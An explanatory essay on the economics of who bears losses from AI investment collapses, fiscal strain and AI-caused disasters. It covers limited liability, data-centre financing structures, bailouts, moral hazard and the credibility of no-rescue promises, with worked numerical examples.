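# How expectations about who bears losses from AI-driven shocks shape developer and investor behaviour

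## Who can be left with the loss

AI developers and their investors take large financial risks, and some of their systems could also endanger other people. When a risk goes wrong, the loss may fall on the company's owners, lenders or insurers, on the people the system harmed, or on taxpayers. Contracts and bankruptcy law determine part of this in advance, and governments decide the rest at the time, often in a hurry. Developers and investors must make decisions before anyone knows the outcome, so they act on what they expect. Economists have studied such expectations for decades, mostly in banking, and usually worry about moral hazard, which is when people take more risk, or less care, because someone else will bear part of the loss.

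### Three kinds of shock

An AI-driven shock is a sudden, large loss from a collapse in AI investment, AI's effect on public finances, or harm that an AI system causes. These three kinds of shock differ in what people lose and who loses first.

In an investment collapse, share prices fall first, as investors decide that AI companies and data centres (the buildings full of specialised chips on which AI models run) will earn less than they had hoped. Shareholders lose at once, but lenders lose only if borrowers then fail to repay, so a fall in share prices is a poor guide to how many loans will go unpaid. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp, who teaches entrepreneurship at the business school, calculates that a severe reassessment of AI debt could take $10 trillion to $14 trillion off the value of AI-linked shares but cause only $60 billion to $140 billion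 of lasting losses on loans and bonds. He offers the share figure as a stress assumption, not a forecast.

If AI displaced many workers quickly, governments would collect less income and payroll tax and pay more in unemployment benefits, possibly within the same year. They would bear the loss first, then pass it on through higher taxes, reduced services or more borrowing. This strain on public budgets could occur even if no company failed, and it would leave governments less able to rescue anyone else after a crash or a disaster.

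The victims of a disaster bear the loss first, in lives, health and property. Whether they recover anything from the developer depends on liability law, insurance and the developer's assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for the most capable AI systems, gives the example of AI agents that cause mass deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure, either because a criminal directed them or because law-abiding operators lost control of them. Unlike shareholders and lenders, the victims of such an event did not accept the risk in return for a profit.

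### Owners, lenders and limited liability

A company can raise money by selling equity, meaning shares, or by borrowing. Shareholders own the company and keep whatever remains after it has paid everyone else. Debt is a fixed claim, so the lender gets back the original sum plus the agreed interest, and no more, however well the company does.

Suppose a company owns assets worth *V* and owes *D*. If it closes, the lenders collect the smaller of *V* and *D*. The shareholders get *V* − *D* if that is positive and nothing otherwise. With assets of $100 million and debts of $70 million, the shareholders' stake is worth $30 million. If the assets fall to $80 million, the shareholders lose $20 million and the lenders lose nothing. If the assets fall to $50 million, the shareholders lose their whole $30 million and the lenders lose $20 million.

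Limited liability caps the shareholders' loss at $30 million. The law treats a company as separate from its owners, so a shareholder can lose what she paid for her shares but does not owe the company's debts. Lenders know this and can charge for the risk, but accident victims have no way to do so, and they can't collect from the shareholders either. If a company with $100 million of assets causes $1 billion of harm, the victims bear at least $900 million of the loss unless an insurer or the state pays.

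Bankruptcy law sets the order in which claims are paid. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* (2015), a guide from the US securities regulator, explains that bondholders, suppliers and employees all rank ahead of ordinary shareholders. Under Chapter 7 of the US bankruptcy code, a trustee sells the company's assets and pays creditors from the proceeds. Under Chapter 11, the company keeps operating while it renegotiates its debts. The reorganisation plan usually cancels the old shares and gives new ones to the creditors, so shareholders can lose their entire investment even if the company survives.

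### The loss order of a data centre

The loss order is the sequence in which owners, lenders, guarantors and others absorb a loss. For a data centre it can be hard to follow, because the firm that uses the building often does not own it. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes a common arrangement. Sponsors set up a separate company for one project and put in equity, and that company borrows from private lenders to buy or build the data centre. A large technology firm signs a long lease, may add guarantees, and pays the rent that services the debt. Most of the debt stays off the technology firm's own balance sheet, and the BIS calls the result "shadow borrowing". The arrangement transfers risk but does not reduce the total. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh points out in *Financing the AI Buildout*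 (2026) that such deals separate the users of computing power from the owners of the buildings, and both from the people who bear the financial risk.

Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion. The developer (here the property firm that builds the site, not a company that trains AI models) and its partners put in $200 million of equity. Lenders supply the other $800 million, a debt share at the top of the 70–80% range that Van Nieuwerburgh considers likely for such buildings. Senior lenders provide $600 million and are repaid first from any sale. Junior lenders provide $200 million, are repaid after the senior lenders, and charge more interest. Then the tenant leaves, nobody replaces it, and the lenders sell the site.

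| Sale price ($ million) | Owners lose | Junior lenders lose | Senior lenders lose | Guarantor's bill, if it promised lenders $800 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 700 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 500 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 300 |

The developer loses its stake and the profit it hoped for, and its own shares fall in value. Because a separate company owns the project, the lenders normally cannot claim the developer's other property. The last column shows a private guarantee, a promise by one company to cover another's debt, lease or unsold capacity. If a guarantor pays, the lenders in that row lose nothing, but the owners still bear their losses.

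A guarantee protects lenders only if the guarantor can pay, however. Hepp discusses a chip maker that guarantees loans secured by its own chips. A slump in demand for AI would depress both the price of used chips and the chip maker's business, so the guarantee would be weakest when lenders needed it. If the chip maker could not pay, the loss would fall back on the lenders, starting with the junior ones.

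The lenders mostly lend other people's money. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) describes how borrowers have data-centre debt divided into slices of differing risk and sold to insurers and pension funds. Much of the rest of the debt comes from private credit, meaning loans by investment funds instead of banks. In his working paper *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), Hepp expects lasting losses to fall first on those funds and on specialist AI lenders, and ultimately on the pension plans, university endowments and insurers that invest in them. Banks tend to hold the safer senior claims. Hepp adds that an institution may look diversified because it owns technology shares, infrastructure funds and data-centre debt, even though all three depend on the same demand for AI computing.

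How much this would hurt an ordinary saver is uncertain. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) found that euro area financial institutions have limited direct exposure to private credit. The larger danger for insurers and pension funds is second-round losses, which occur when trouble spreads to other loans, bonds and shares. According to Asia Business Daily's *ECB* report, pension funds could lose 5–6% of their total assets in the ECB's severe scenario, which covers a shock to all private credit, not only AI lending. When a fund loses money, a saver with an individual retirement account has less, whereas an employer that has promised fixed pensions must first try to fill the gap.

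No contract puts taxpayers in this sequence. In *Overt and Covert Bailouts*, the American law professor Cheryl Block (1992) describes a Chapter 11 reorganisation as a kind of private bailout, in which people who already have money at stake make sacrifices to keep a firm going. In her account, a public bailout extends those sacrifices to taxpayers.

### Overt and covert rescue

Block defines a bailout as government help that officials specifically intend for enterprises in financial distress, to prevent their failure. Ordinary subsidies differ because governments give them to encourage some activity, whether or not the recipient is in trouble. Rescue is a slightly wider term for any public support that spares private parties losses they would otherwise bear, including support that reaches only a failed firm's lenders or customers.

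Overt support is easy to recognise. One form is cash. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress approved a $15 billion package for the airlines, part of it in direct payments. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, describes that package and also lists share purchases as overt support. The US Treasury bought preferred shares in banks in 2008. A third form is a loan guarantee, under which the state pays only if the borrower does not. In 1971 Congress authorised $250 million of guarantees for any major enterprise that met certain conditions. The aircraft maker Lockheed wanted exactly that sum, and Block notes that no other firm ever received help under the law.

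A guarantee can end up costing the government nothing. Chrysler repaid all $1.2 billion it borrowed under a 1979 guarantee, and the government made $311 million from warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Block still counts this as a bailout because the government took a risk that commercial lenders had refused.

Governments can give covert support through taxes and regulation. In 1981 Congress gave tax breaks to healthy savings and loan associations (American mortgage lenders) that took over failing ones, and let economically distressed steel companies delay compliance with clean-air rules. Block also includes trade barriers. In 1983 the Reagan administration raised tariffs on foreign motorcycles with engines above 700 cubic centimetres, and Harley-Davidson was the only American firm that made engines of that size.

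Relief from liability is harder to classify. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear plant operators to buy all the private accident insurance they could get, then $60 million, and committed the federal government to cover the next $500 million. Operators owed nothing beyond $560 million, so injured people effectively bore the rest. Because Congress did this openly and before any accident, Block classifies it as a "prospective" bailout rather than a covert one. But its cost is hidden, because it appears in no budget unless a reactor fails.

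The law has changed since, and accounts of it differ. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a similar scheme for AI, describes three layers of cover: about $500 million from insurers, about $13 billion from the nuclear industry collectively, and the government above that. But Block reported in 1992 that the government no longer explicitly agreed to indemnify anyone. Congress had promised only to review a larger accident and take whatever action it found necessary. On her reading, the top layer is closer to an implicit guarantee, a widespread belief that the state will pay, than to an explicit one, which binds it to pay.

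People also disagree about where covert rescue begins. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that a US bill on permits is full of giveaways to the AI sector. By Block's definition, the bill would be a bailout only if the companies were in distress and legislators meant to save them. Easier permits for an industry that can still raise money look more like an ordinary subsidy, though the same rules could help keep companies alive if they lost access to funding. Block (2010), in *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, proposed disclosure as the remedy for such ambiguity, calling for the federal budget to account for help given through taxes and regulation.

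### Whom a rescue protects

When the state is said to rescue a company, it may have protected only some of the people with money at stake in it. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) announced that all its depositors would have their money the next Monday. Shareholders and certain unsecured lenders got no protection, the senior managers lost their jobs, and other banks were to cover the cost through a special charge. Open Markets Institute calls the operation a covert bailout, referring to the wealthy technology investors and founders who had kept far more than the insured $250,000 in their accounts, rather than to the bank's shareholders.

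A government can also save a service and let the firm that provides it fail. Congress refused to fund a bailout of the Penn Central railroad, which went bankrupt in June 1970, and then passed legislation to salvage the useful parts of its network. Amtrak, the publicly funded passenger railway, followed in 1971. If hospitals or ministries had come to depend on an AI company's models, a government could similarly keep the models running under a new owner, cancel the old shares and leave the lenders with a loss.

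Each kind of protection affects different decisions. The prospect of a rescue for the company itself affects how much managers and shareholders choose to build and how carefully they test it. Lenders decide whom to fund and at what interest rate based on whether they expect to get their money back, even if the firm disappears. Customers who are confident that the service will continue have less reason to pay for a second supplier.

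The separation is incomplete, though. Block observes that when deposit insurance pays a failed bank's customers, it covers a debt the bank would otherwise owe, and the insurance had helped the bank attract those deposits. Protecting lenders also benefits the company they lend to, since it can borrow more cheaply when they feel safe.

### Why a rescue can matter before it happens

A lender sets the interest rate when it makes the loan. Suppose it lends $100 for one year to a firm that has a 10% chance of failing and repaying nothing. Leaving aside its own costs, the lender must ask for about $111 to break even. If it believes the government would repay it in half of all such failures, it expects to collect 95 times in 100 and needs only about $105. A project that could not have paid 11% interest may go ahead at 5%. If the firm then fails and the government does nothing, the lender was wrong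 to expect a rescue, but the borrower has already spent the money. A rescue that nobody foresaw cannot have influenced the original loan, though it may well influence the next one.

Something like this happened with Fannie Mae, a mortgage company with federal ties, and similar enterprises. In a 1991 report that Block cites, the US government's audit office said the government had no legal obligation to protect their creditors, who still behaved "like insured depositors".

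Evidence of the same belief about AI companies is thinner. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure, then backed away from the idea after a public outcry. The Open Markets Institute takes this as a hint that the industry expects to need a bailout. The episode shows that an executive had public support in mind, but not that any lender charged less as a result.

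*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out two conditions for a similar effect in the case of disasters. The catastrophe must be large enough to force an emergency government response, and people must see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that the government would support it afterwards. The paper also notes that a disaster might instead bring a regulatory backlash. A developer that expects a backlash and no public money has a reason to take more care.

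## How an expected rescue changes a decision

Lenders who expect the state to repay them charge less interest, but cheaper credit does not by itself make a borrower reckless. A firm could build the same data centre with the same care and keep the savings. An expected rescue does harm before it happens only if it makes a riskier plan more attractive than a safer one to the people choosing between them. Economists first worked out how protection can do this by studying insurance, and they took the term "moral hazard" from the insurance industry.

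### What counts as moral hazard

In 1963 the economist Kenneth Arrow, in *Uncertainty and Medical Care*, described moral hazard as the effect of insurance on incentives. Ideally, he wrote, people would insure only against events outside their control. House fires are largely outside an owner's control, but carelessness makes them more likely and a few owners commit arson. Arrow still thought the case for insurance was overwhelming, and wanted governments to provide it where markets did not.

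Mark Pauly replied to Arrow in 1968 that full insurance may not be the best policy if being insured changes behaviour. Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history from the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, reproduces the central passage. Pauly wrote that insured patients seek more treatment out of "rational economic behavior", not "moral perfidy", because other policyholders share the cost. Arrow conceded the point in print. By Pauly's reasoning, an AI developer that expects a rescue could take more risk just by weighing its own costs against its own gains, even if it is not naturally dishonest or reckless.

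Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, modelled the problem mathematically. An agent and a principal share an uncertain payoff. The agent takes an action that changes the probabilities of the possible results, and the principal sees the result but not the action, so their contract can reward or punish only results. A contract that removed all of the agent's risk would also remove the reason to make an effort, so the best available contract leaves the agent with some risk. In accident insurance, this is the deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. An insurer that could see the policyholder's actions perfectly could penalise carelessness instead. Holmstrom also showed that even imperfect information about the action can make both sides better off, which helps explain why insurers inspect and employers supervise.

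Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, apply this model to a company that sells software for diagnosing disease. The company can reduce misdiagnoses by collecting more training data, but its insurer sees only the losses, not the effort. Some losses come from unforeseeable software behaviour that the company could not prevent. If the insurer pays a share *ρ* of each loss, the company pays 1 − *ρ*. At full cover, the company pays nothing for losses, so the policy gives it no financial reason to spend money on better data.

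A rescue fits the insurance model imperfectly. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, reserve the term "moral hazard" for people who have a contract with each other. A factory that pollutes a city's river has no contract with the people who drink from it, so economists call the damage an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders. Taxpayers have no contract with AI developers either, so on a strict reading the cost of an unpromised rescue is also an externality. Parra and Winter admit that the boundary is tenuous, since law and social norms can be treated as a kind of contract. But the difference matters in practice because an insurer that cannot see its customer's behaviour can still set a deductible, demand an inspection or raise the premium. A government that has promised nothing has no policy in which to write such terms, even if it sees the danger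 clearly.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that expected rescues lead AI developers and investors to take more risk rests on four premises:

1. Developers or investors expect a rescue.
2. The rescue would protect the people who decide, or the people who fund them.
3. They do not pay the full price of that protection.
4. They respond by taking more risk.

The argument fails if any one of these premises is false. An implicit guarantee is enough to satisfy the first, and people may not believe a government that promises never to rescue anyone. But if owners and lenders expected the state to save only an AI company's service while they lost everything, the expected rescue would give neither group a reason to gamble.

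A rescue that protects only lenders can still change shareholders' behaviour, because expecting it lowers the cost of borrowing. Without that effect, it is not obvious why shareholders would behave differently if they lose everything whether or not the state steps in. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey of research on how failures spread between banks, points out that the shareholders who control a bank may gain nothing from a bailout that saves its debt-holders. It adds that managers have reasons to avoid insolvency that are unrelated to the share price.

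### A worked example

Suppose a company needs 100 to build a data centre. Its owners put in 20 and lenders supply 80. The interest rate on a riskless loan is zero, and everyone cares only about average returns. Under the safe plan, the company signs a tenant before it builds, and the project returns 112 for certain. Under the risky plan, it builds first and hopes that demand for AI computing will grow. The project then returns 160 with probability 0.6 and 30 with probability 0.4, or 108 on average. The safe plan is therefore better by 4 for owners and lenders together.

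If lenders can see the plan and expect no rescue, they ask for 80 back on the safe plan, which leaves the owners 32. On the risky plan, the lenders would get only 30 after a failure, so they need a repayment *F* high enough that 0.6*F* + 0.4 × 30 = 80, which gives *F* = 113.3. The owners would then expect 0.6 × (160 − 113.3) = 28, or 4 less than on the safe plan. They choose the safe plan because they would bear the full 4 that the risky plan would waste.

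Now suppose that everyone thinks there is a probability *p* that the state will make the lenders whole if the project fails. The owners would still lose their entire stake. The lenders break even when they ask for

*F* = (68 + 12*p*) / (0.6 + 0.4*p*)

and the owners expect 0.6 × (160 − *F*) from the risky plan.

| Chance of rescue after failure | Lenders ask for | Owners expect from risky plan | Average public payment |
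|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 113.3 | 28.0 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 108.1 | 31.1 | 3.1 |
| 13% | 106.7 | 32.0 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 101.4 | 35.1 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 92.5 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 80.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 |

The safe plan still pays the owners 32, so they switch to the worse plan once *p* passes about 13%, the point where the average public payment equals the 4 they lose by switching. Lenders only break even in every row, because competition forces them to pass the full value of the protection on to the owners, who have a smaller debt to repay when the project succeeds. A rescue that leaves shareholders with nothing can therefore still change their choice.

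The 13% figure depends on the numbers in the example. If success returned 150 instead of 160, the risky plan would be 10 worse than the safe one, and the owners would switch only above 37.5%. They would never choose a plan more than 20 worse than the safe one, because the state pays at most 20 on average. A rescue that everyone thinks certain can therefore make a mediocre project worth attempting, but not every bad one.

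The example also shows that a full price for the rescue has to rise with the risk the firm actually takes. Suppose the rescue is certain and the state charges the owners 20 for protecting the risky plan and nothing for protecting the safe one. The risky plan is then worth 28 to the owners again, against 32 for the safe plan, so they choose the safe plan. A flat fee of 10 on either plan would raise money but wouldn't change the owners' choice, because the risky plan would be worth 38 to them and the safe plan 22.

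### Risk shifting without a rescue

The owners can take the same gamble when nobody expects public money. Suppose the lenders cannot see which plan the owners will follow, trust them to choose the safe one, and ask for only 80 back. The owners now expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 from the risky plan and 32 from the safe one, so they take the risky one. They would also expect 48 if a rescue were certain, but here the extra money comes from the lenders, who get back only 60 on average.

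This is risk shifting, in which owners choose a riskier plan because lenders bear much of the loss if it fails. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, compare it to playing poker with money borrowed at a fixed interest rate and one's own liability limited to a small stake. They treat shares as an option, a right to buy the firm back from its lenders for the sum it owes. A wider spread of results makes the option more valuable, because the owners keep the extra gains and can walk away from the extra losses. In their notation the owners' benefit from switching plans is

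*S*₂ − *S*₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂) − (*V*₁ − *V*₂)

where *S* is the value of the shares, *B* the value of the debt, *V* the value of the whole firm, and the numbers stand for the safe and risky plans. With a debt of 80, the lenders lose 20 and the firm as a whole loses 4, so the owners gain 16.

Lenders do not stay trusting for long, however. If they expect the owners to gamble, they ask for 113.3 from the start. The safe plan returns only 112, which would leave the owners nothing, so the owners gamble and expect 28. If they could have credibly promised to follow the safe plan, they would have had 32. Jensen and Meckling's central point is that owners bear the cost of their lenders' distrust, and so have a reason to limit their own choices.

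They can do this with covenants, loan terms that restrict what the borrower may do. Jensen and Meckling mention limits on dividends and further borrowing, and requirements to keep enough working capital. Owners may also pay an outside auditor to check their accounts. In the data-centre example, a covenant might forbid construction before a tenant has signed. If enforcing it cost 1, the owners would have 31 instead of 28, so they would agree to it. In *Stockholder, Manager, and Creditor Interests*, Jensen and Smith extend this analysis to the terms of leases and insurance contracts.

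Owners are also more likely to choose the safe plan when they put in more of their own money. With the repayment fixed in advance, they prefer the safe plan only if they owe 40 or less, so they would have to put in at least 60 of the 100 themselves. Jensen and Meckling doubt that anyone would lend $100 million to a firm in which the entrepreneur had invested $10,000.

None of these checks is complete. A covenant that fully protected lenders would have to cover most of what the company does, and Jensen and Meckling suspect that lenders would end up running the company. A bank can check whether a data centre has a tenant much more easily than it can check whether an AI developer has tested a model thoroughly. The economists Eugene Fama and Merton Miller, however, thought conflicts between shareholders and lenders were probably unimportant in practice, because an investment worth more than it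 costs usually makes the debt safer. Jensen and Meckling answered that the size of the problem was an empirical question. Their own example was of projects that benefit shareholders but reduce the firm's value.

### How a guarantee weakens the lender's checks

If the state is certain to repay them, the lenders get 80 under either plan. They have no reason to spend 1 on enforcing a covenant, and the owners would lose 16 by accepting one, so neither side wants it, even though neither has deceived anyone. Uncertain protection has the same effect, but weaker. When enforcement costs 1, the safe plan is worth only 31 to the owners, and a chance of rescue just below 10% is enough for them to prefer the gamble at a price the lenders will accept.

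Banks offer a parallel. According to *Bank Failures* (2026), a research survey, deposit insurance reduces the withdrawals by worried depositors that would otherwise discipline an insolvent bank. Expectations can also matter separately from rules. Falasconi (2026) estimates that ignoring the decline in bailout expectations would double the apparent importance of tighter regulation for banks' cost of credit.

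The effect of a guarantee depends heavily on whether the guarantor can set terms. A chip maker that guarantees a data-centre loan takes on the lenders' incentive to inspect the project and can demand covenants before it signs. A state that issues an explicit guarantee can do the same. With an implicit guarantee, lenders inspect less and nobody inspects in their place. Risk shifting under limited liability leaves the loss with lenders, who could have refused the loan or charged more for it, whereas an implicit guarantee moves the loss to taxpayers, who had neither option.

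### Other reasons to take the same gamble

An AI company that builds a data centre without a tenant, or releases a model after hurried testing, may not expect a rescue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists several other distortions that can produce such choices. Its survey of the leading AI developers finds that they are racing for market share, which they see as a matter of survival, and that there is overconfidence in the industry, which is young and has many venture-backed firms.

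Holmstrom's basic model rules out overconfidence, a mistake about the odds, by assuming that both sides agree on the probabilities. Suppose the owners put the risky plan's chance of success at 70%, while the lenders stay at 60% and ask for 113.3. The owners now expect about 32.7 from the risky plan and prefer it even without a rescue, so a believable refusal to rescue them would not change their choice.

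In a race, owners who choose the risky plan may be judging the odds correctly. If signing a tenant first took an extra year and let a rival win customers, the safe plan might return 105 instead of 112. That would leave the owners 25, less than the 28 they expect from the risky plan. The risky plan would then be better for them even after they paid the lenders in full for the risk. Any harm would fall on others, for instance if speed made an accident more likely.

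Parra and Winter distinguish adverse selection from moral hazard by timing. In adverse selection, one side already knows something the other does not when they sign a contract, whereas in moral hazard both start with the same information and the hidden action comes later. If a government offered loan guarantees to data-centre companies for a flat fee, those that already knew their projects were shaky would have the most reason to apply. The programme could lose a great deal of money without changing any company's plans. Better screening would reduce those losses, but it would not stop a sound applicant from taking more risk after receiving a guarantee.

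These causes can also combine, which makes it hard to tell which one led to a particular decision. An owner who believes the chance of success is 65% expects 30.3 from the risky plan without a rescue, and so stays with the safe plan. A rescue probability of about 5% would change that owner's choice, compared with 13% for someone who had the odds right. In an industry of optimists, even a small chance of public money can therefore change a decision. Isolating the effect of an expected rescue means asking whether the same people, with the same beliefs and the same rivals, would have chosen differently if nobody had expected help.

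### When protection makes a firm more careful

Banking economists have challenged the premise that protected firms take more risk. Protection can make a firm's future profits more secure, which gives the firm more to lose if it fails. Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999), in *Bank Bailouts*, considered a central bank that commits to rescue banks only in certain circumstances, such as after a shock to the whole economy. They found that this commitment creates a "value effect", which reduces risk-taking by more than moral hazard increases it.

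An expected rescue could make managers more careful or less, depending on which losses it covers. Suppose a firm will earn later profits worth 100 if it survives the year. There is a 20% chance of a slump that would destroy it however careful its managers are. Taking care would reduce its chance of failing through its own mistakes by 10 percentage points. Without a rescue, care helps only if the slump does not come, so it is worth 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8. If the state promises to protect the firm from the slump, but not from its own mistakes, care is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. If care costs 9, managers will take it only with this promise. But if the state also promised to cover losses from the managers' mistakes, care would be worth nothing to them.

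The result depends on Arrow's condition that the insured event should be outside the insured party's control, which is hard to apply to AI. One data-centre company cannot prevent a general fall in demand for AI computing, but it chooses how much to borrow and whether to build without a tenant. After a crash, officials would have to determine whether each firm failed because of the slump or its own decisions, and many would have failed because of both. Protection is usually harder to justify for an accident caused by a developer's own model, since the developer's testing affects how likely the accident is.

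The failure of other firms is another danger that a careful firm cannot fully control. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, ask whether anyone would watch their cholesterol on a plane that was likely to crash. A passenger with a parachute has more reason to eat sensibly, and a bank that the state will shield from other banks' failures has more reason to check its borrowers. In their basic model, holding the other bank's behaviour fixed, a likelier rescue makes a bank more careful when

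*α*(1 − *q*) > *δ*

Here 1 − *q* is the chance that the other bank fails, *α* is the chance that its failure would bring down this one, and *δ* is the share of profits that the owners of a failed bank keep after a rescue. If the other bank has a 20% chance of failing and half of such failures would spread, the left side is 10%. A rescue then encourages care only if the owners of a failed bank keep less than 10% of the profits they would have made.

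How far this applies to AI depends on how the companies are connected. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski contrast banks with carmakers, for whom a competitor's bankruptcy is an opportunity. Two AI developers that compete for customers are like carmakers. If they also depend on the same lenders and the same chip maker's guarantees, one developer's failure could cut off the other's funding, which would make them more like banks.

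Protection can encourage care even against risks that a firm does control. Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2016), in *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking*, show that the result depends on whether lenders adjust their price to what the borrower actually does. Return to the data-centre company, and suppose that only the risky plan is available. The owners can pay for extra care, which raises the chance of success from 60% to 70% and so adds 13 to the average return. What they gain from it, before its cost, depends on the lenders:

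| Situation | Owners' gain from care |
|---|---:|
| Lenders cannot see the care and expect none; no guarantee | 4.7 |
| State certain to repay lenders | 8.0 |
| Lenders can see the care and charge less for it; no guarantee | 13.0 |

If care costs 6 and lenders cannot see whether owners take it, owners will not pay for it without a guarantee. They owe 113.3, so most of the benefit of a success goes to the lenders. Even if lenders expected care and asked for only 101.4, owners would gain just 5.9 from taking it. A guarantee reduces the debt to 80, which leaves owners enough of the benefit to make care worthwhile. If care costs 10 and lenders can see it, the same guarantee does harm. Owners would otherwise pay for care to get a cheaper loan, but the guarantee makes the loan cheap whether or not they take care, so they don't pay for it.

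Cordella and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of a bank that decides how closely to monitor its borrowers. In their simulation, where the bank has 15% equity, guarantees reduce monitoring only if lenders holding more than 38.5% of the unguaranteed debt respond to the bank's actual behaviour. These lenders must reward the bank for doing better than they expected, not just predict its behaviour correctly on average.

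For AI companies, this implies that a debt guarantee is most likely to distort choices that lenders can observe, such as the size of a site or whether it has a tenant. It does less harm where lenders already had little influence, which probably includes much of a developer's safety testing. The harm is no longer limited in this way if the rescue also protects shareholders. In the example, if the state lets the owners keep 30 after a failure, their gain from care falls from 8 to 5, so they stop paying 6 for it. Cordella and colleagues find that rescuing shareholders always worsens incentives, because it insures them against a risk they control. They recommend wiping out the shareholders and replacing senior managers.

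The case for protection also weakens if the firm can choose how much to borrow. When Cordella and colleagues let the bank choose its mix of debt and equity, guarantees led it to borrow more and take more risk across a broad range of simulated cases. The data-centre example shows why. If rescue is certain and the owners put in 20 of their own money, they expect a net gain of 28 from the risky plan. If they put in only 5 and borrow 95, they expect 34, because the average public payment rises from 20 to 26. They would gain 12 from the safe plan either way.

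Cordella and colleagues focus on banks but note that their model could apply to large companies in other industries, some of which governments have bailed out. Regulators limit how much banks borrow by requiring a minimum of equity. A data-centre company has no such legal minimum. The main limit on its debt is the caution of its lenders, and a guarantee gives them less reason to be cautious.

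## Why a refusal to rescue may not be believed

To prevent the harm that expected rescues can do, a government could announce that it will never carry one out. Developers and lenders may doubt this because they know officials will face a different choice after a crash. By then, firms will already have borrowed and built, so refusing a rescue can no longer make them more careful.

### A promise that costs nothing until a crisis

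Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate it with houses on a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, but once the houses exist, the government does best to protect them with dams and levees. If people were sure the government would never do this, they would live somewhere else. Because people expect protection, they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams. This happens without anyone being foolish or short-sighted, since officials make the best choice open to them at the time.

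A refusal to rescue AI firms can be modelled as a two-step game. First, the state announces that it will not rescue the firms, and they choose a cautious plan or a risky one. The cautious plan earns them 10 for certain. The risky plan earns 20 with probability 0.8 and ends in a crisis with probability 0.2. Second, if the crisis occurs, the state decides again whether to rescue them. The crisis destroys 40 of the firms' value, a loss that a rescue would shift to taxpayers. Without a rescue, the firms bear that loss, and their bankruptcies cost everyone else another 60 in lost jobs, lending and tax revenue.

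| Firms' plan | Outcome | Firms | Everyone else |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | No crisis | +10 | 0 |
| Risky | No crisis | +20 | 0 |
| Risky | Crisis, state refuses | −40 | −60 |
| Risky | Crisis, state rescues | 0 | −40 |

If firms believed the refusal, they would expect 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40 = 8 from the risky plan and would choose the cautious one, which yields 10. But in a crisis, refusing would lead to a loss of 60 and a rescue to a loss of 40, so the state rescues them. Firms can work this out in advance, so they expect 0.8 × 20 = 16 from the risky plan and choose it. Taxpayers lose 0.2 × 40 = 8 on average, which leaves firms and the public together with 8 instead of 10.

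The firms may prefer the risky plan even if they aren't certain of a rescue. If they think the state would rescue them with probability *q*, the risky plan is worth 8 + 8*q*, which exceeds 10 once *q* passes 25%. To deter them, the state would have to convince them that it would refuse a rescue in at least three crises out of four.

Kydland and Prescott express the general problem in calculus. Let *S* be social welfare, *x*₁ and *x*₂ the private decisions in two periods, and *π*₂ the later policy. An official who chooses *π*₂ in the second period takes *x*₁ as given. Someone who could fix the whole plan at the start would also count the term

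(∂*x*₁/∂*π*₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)]

The two plans are the same only if the effect of the expected policy on earlier decisions, multiplied by the effect of those decisions on welfare, is zero. This means that either expectations don't change what firms do, or what firms do doesn't affect anyone's welfare.

Governments do keep some promises of this kind, such as patents, which are Kydland and Prescott's other example. Once a product has been invented, society would gain most by letting everybody copy it, but few people would propose that because it would discourage the next inventor. Lawmakers instead fix a patent term in advance and stick to it. In the game above, the state would also keep its word if breaking it cost more than 20, whether through a legal obstacle, voters' anger or the extra crises that a rescue would encourage. A refusal to rescue can therefore be credible,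 depending on how much a failure would hurt other people compared with the cost of preventing it, and firms can influence that balance.

### Growing and making connections

A firm is too big to fail when its collapse would do such wide damage that people expect the state to prevent it. Suppose that rescuing a firm costs as much as its debts, *D*, and that its failure would cost other people *D*²/50. With debts of 30, the damage is 18, less than the cost of a rescue, so the state lets the firm fail. With debts of 60, the damage is 72, so the state pays. Two firms with debts of 30 could therefore gain protection just by merging. The formula is only an assumption, and the failure of a large firm with few connections might do little harm. A firm can also raise the damage by signing contracts that leave banks, suppliers or governments exposed to its failure.

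The 2008 crisis shows how hard it can be for a government to keep refusing rescues. According to the Open Markets Institute, public anger at the March rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns did much to persuade regulators to let Lehman Brothers fail in September. Investors almost immediately lost confidence in the insurer AIG, and the Federal Reserve rescued it. Officials also helped strong banks absorb weak ones. JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch, and Wells Fargo merged with Wachovia. Any later promise of no bailouts would therefore have to cover larger banks.

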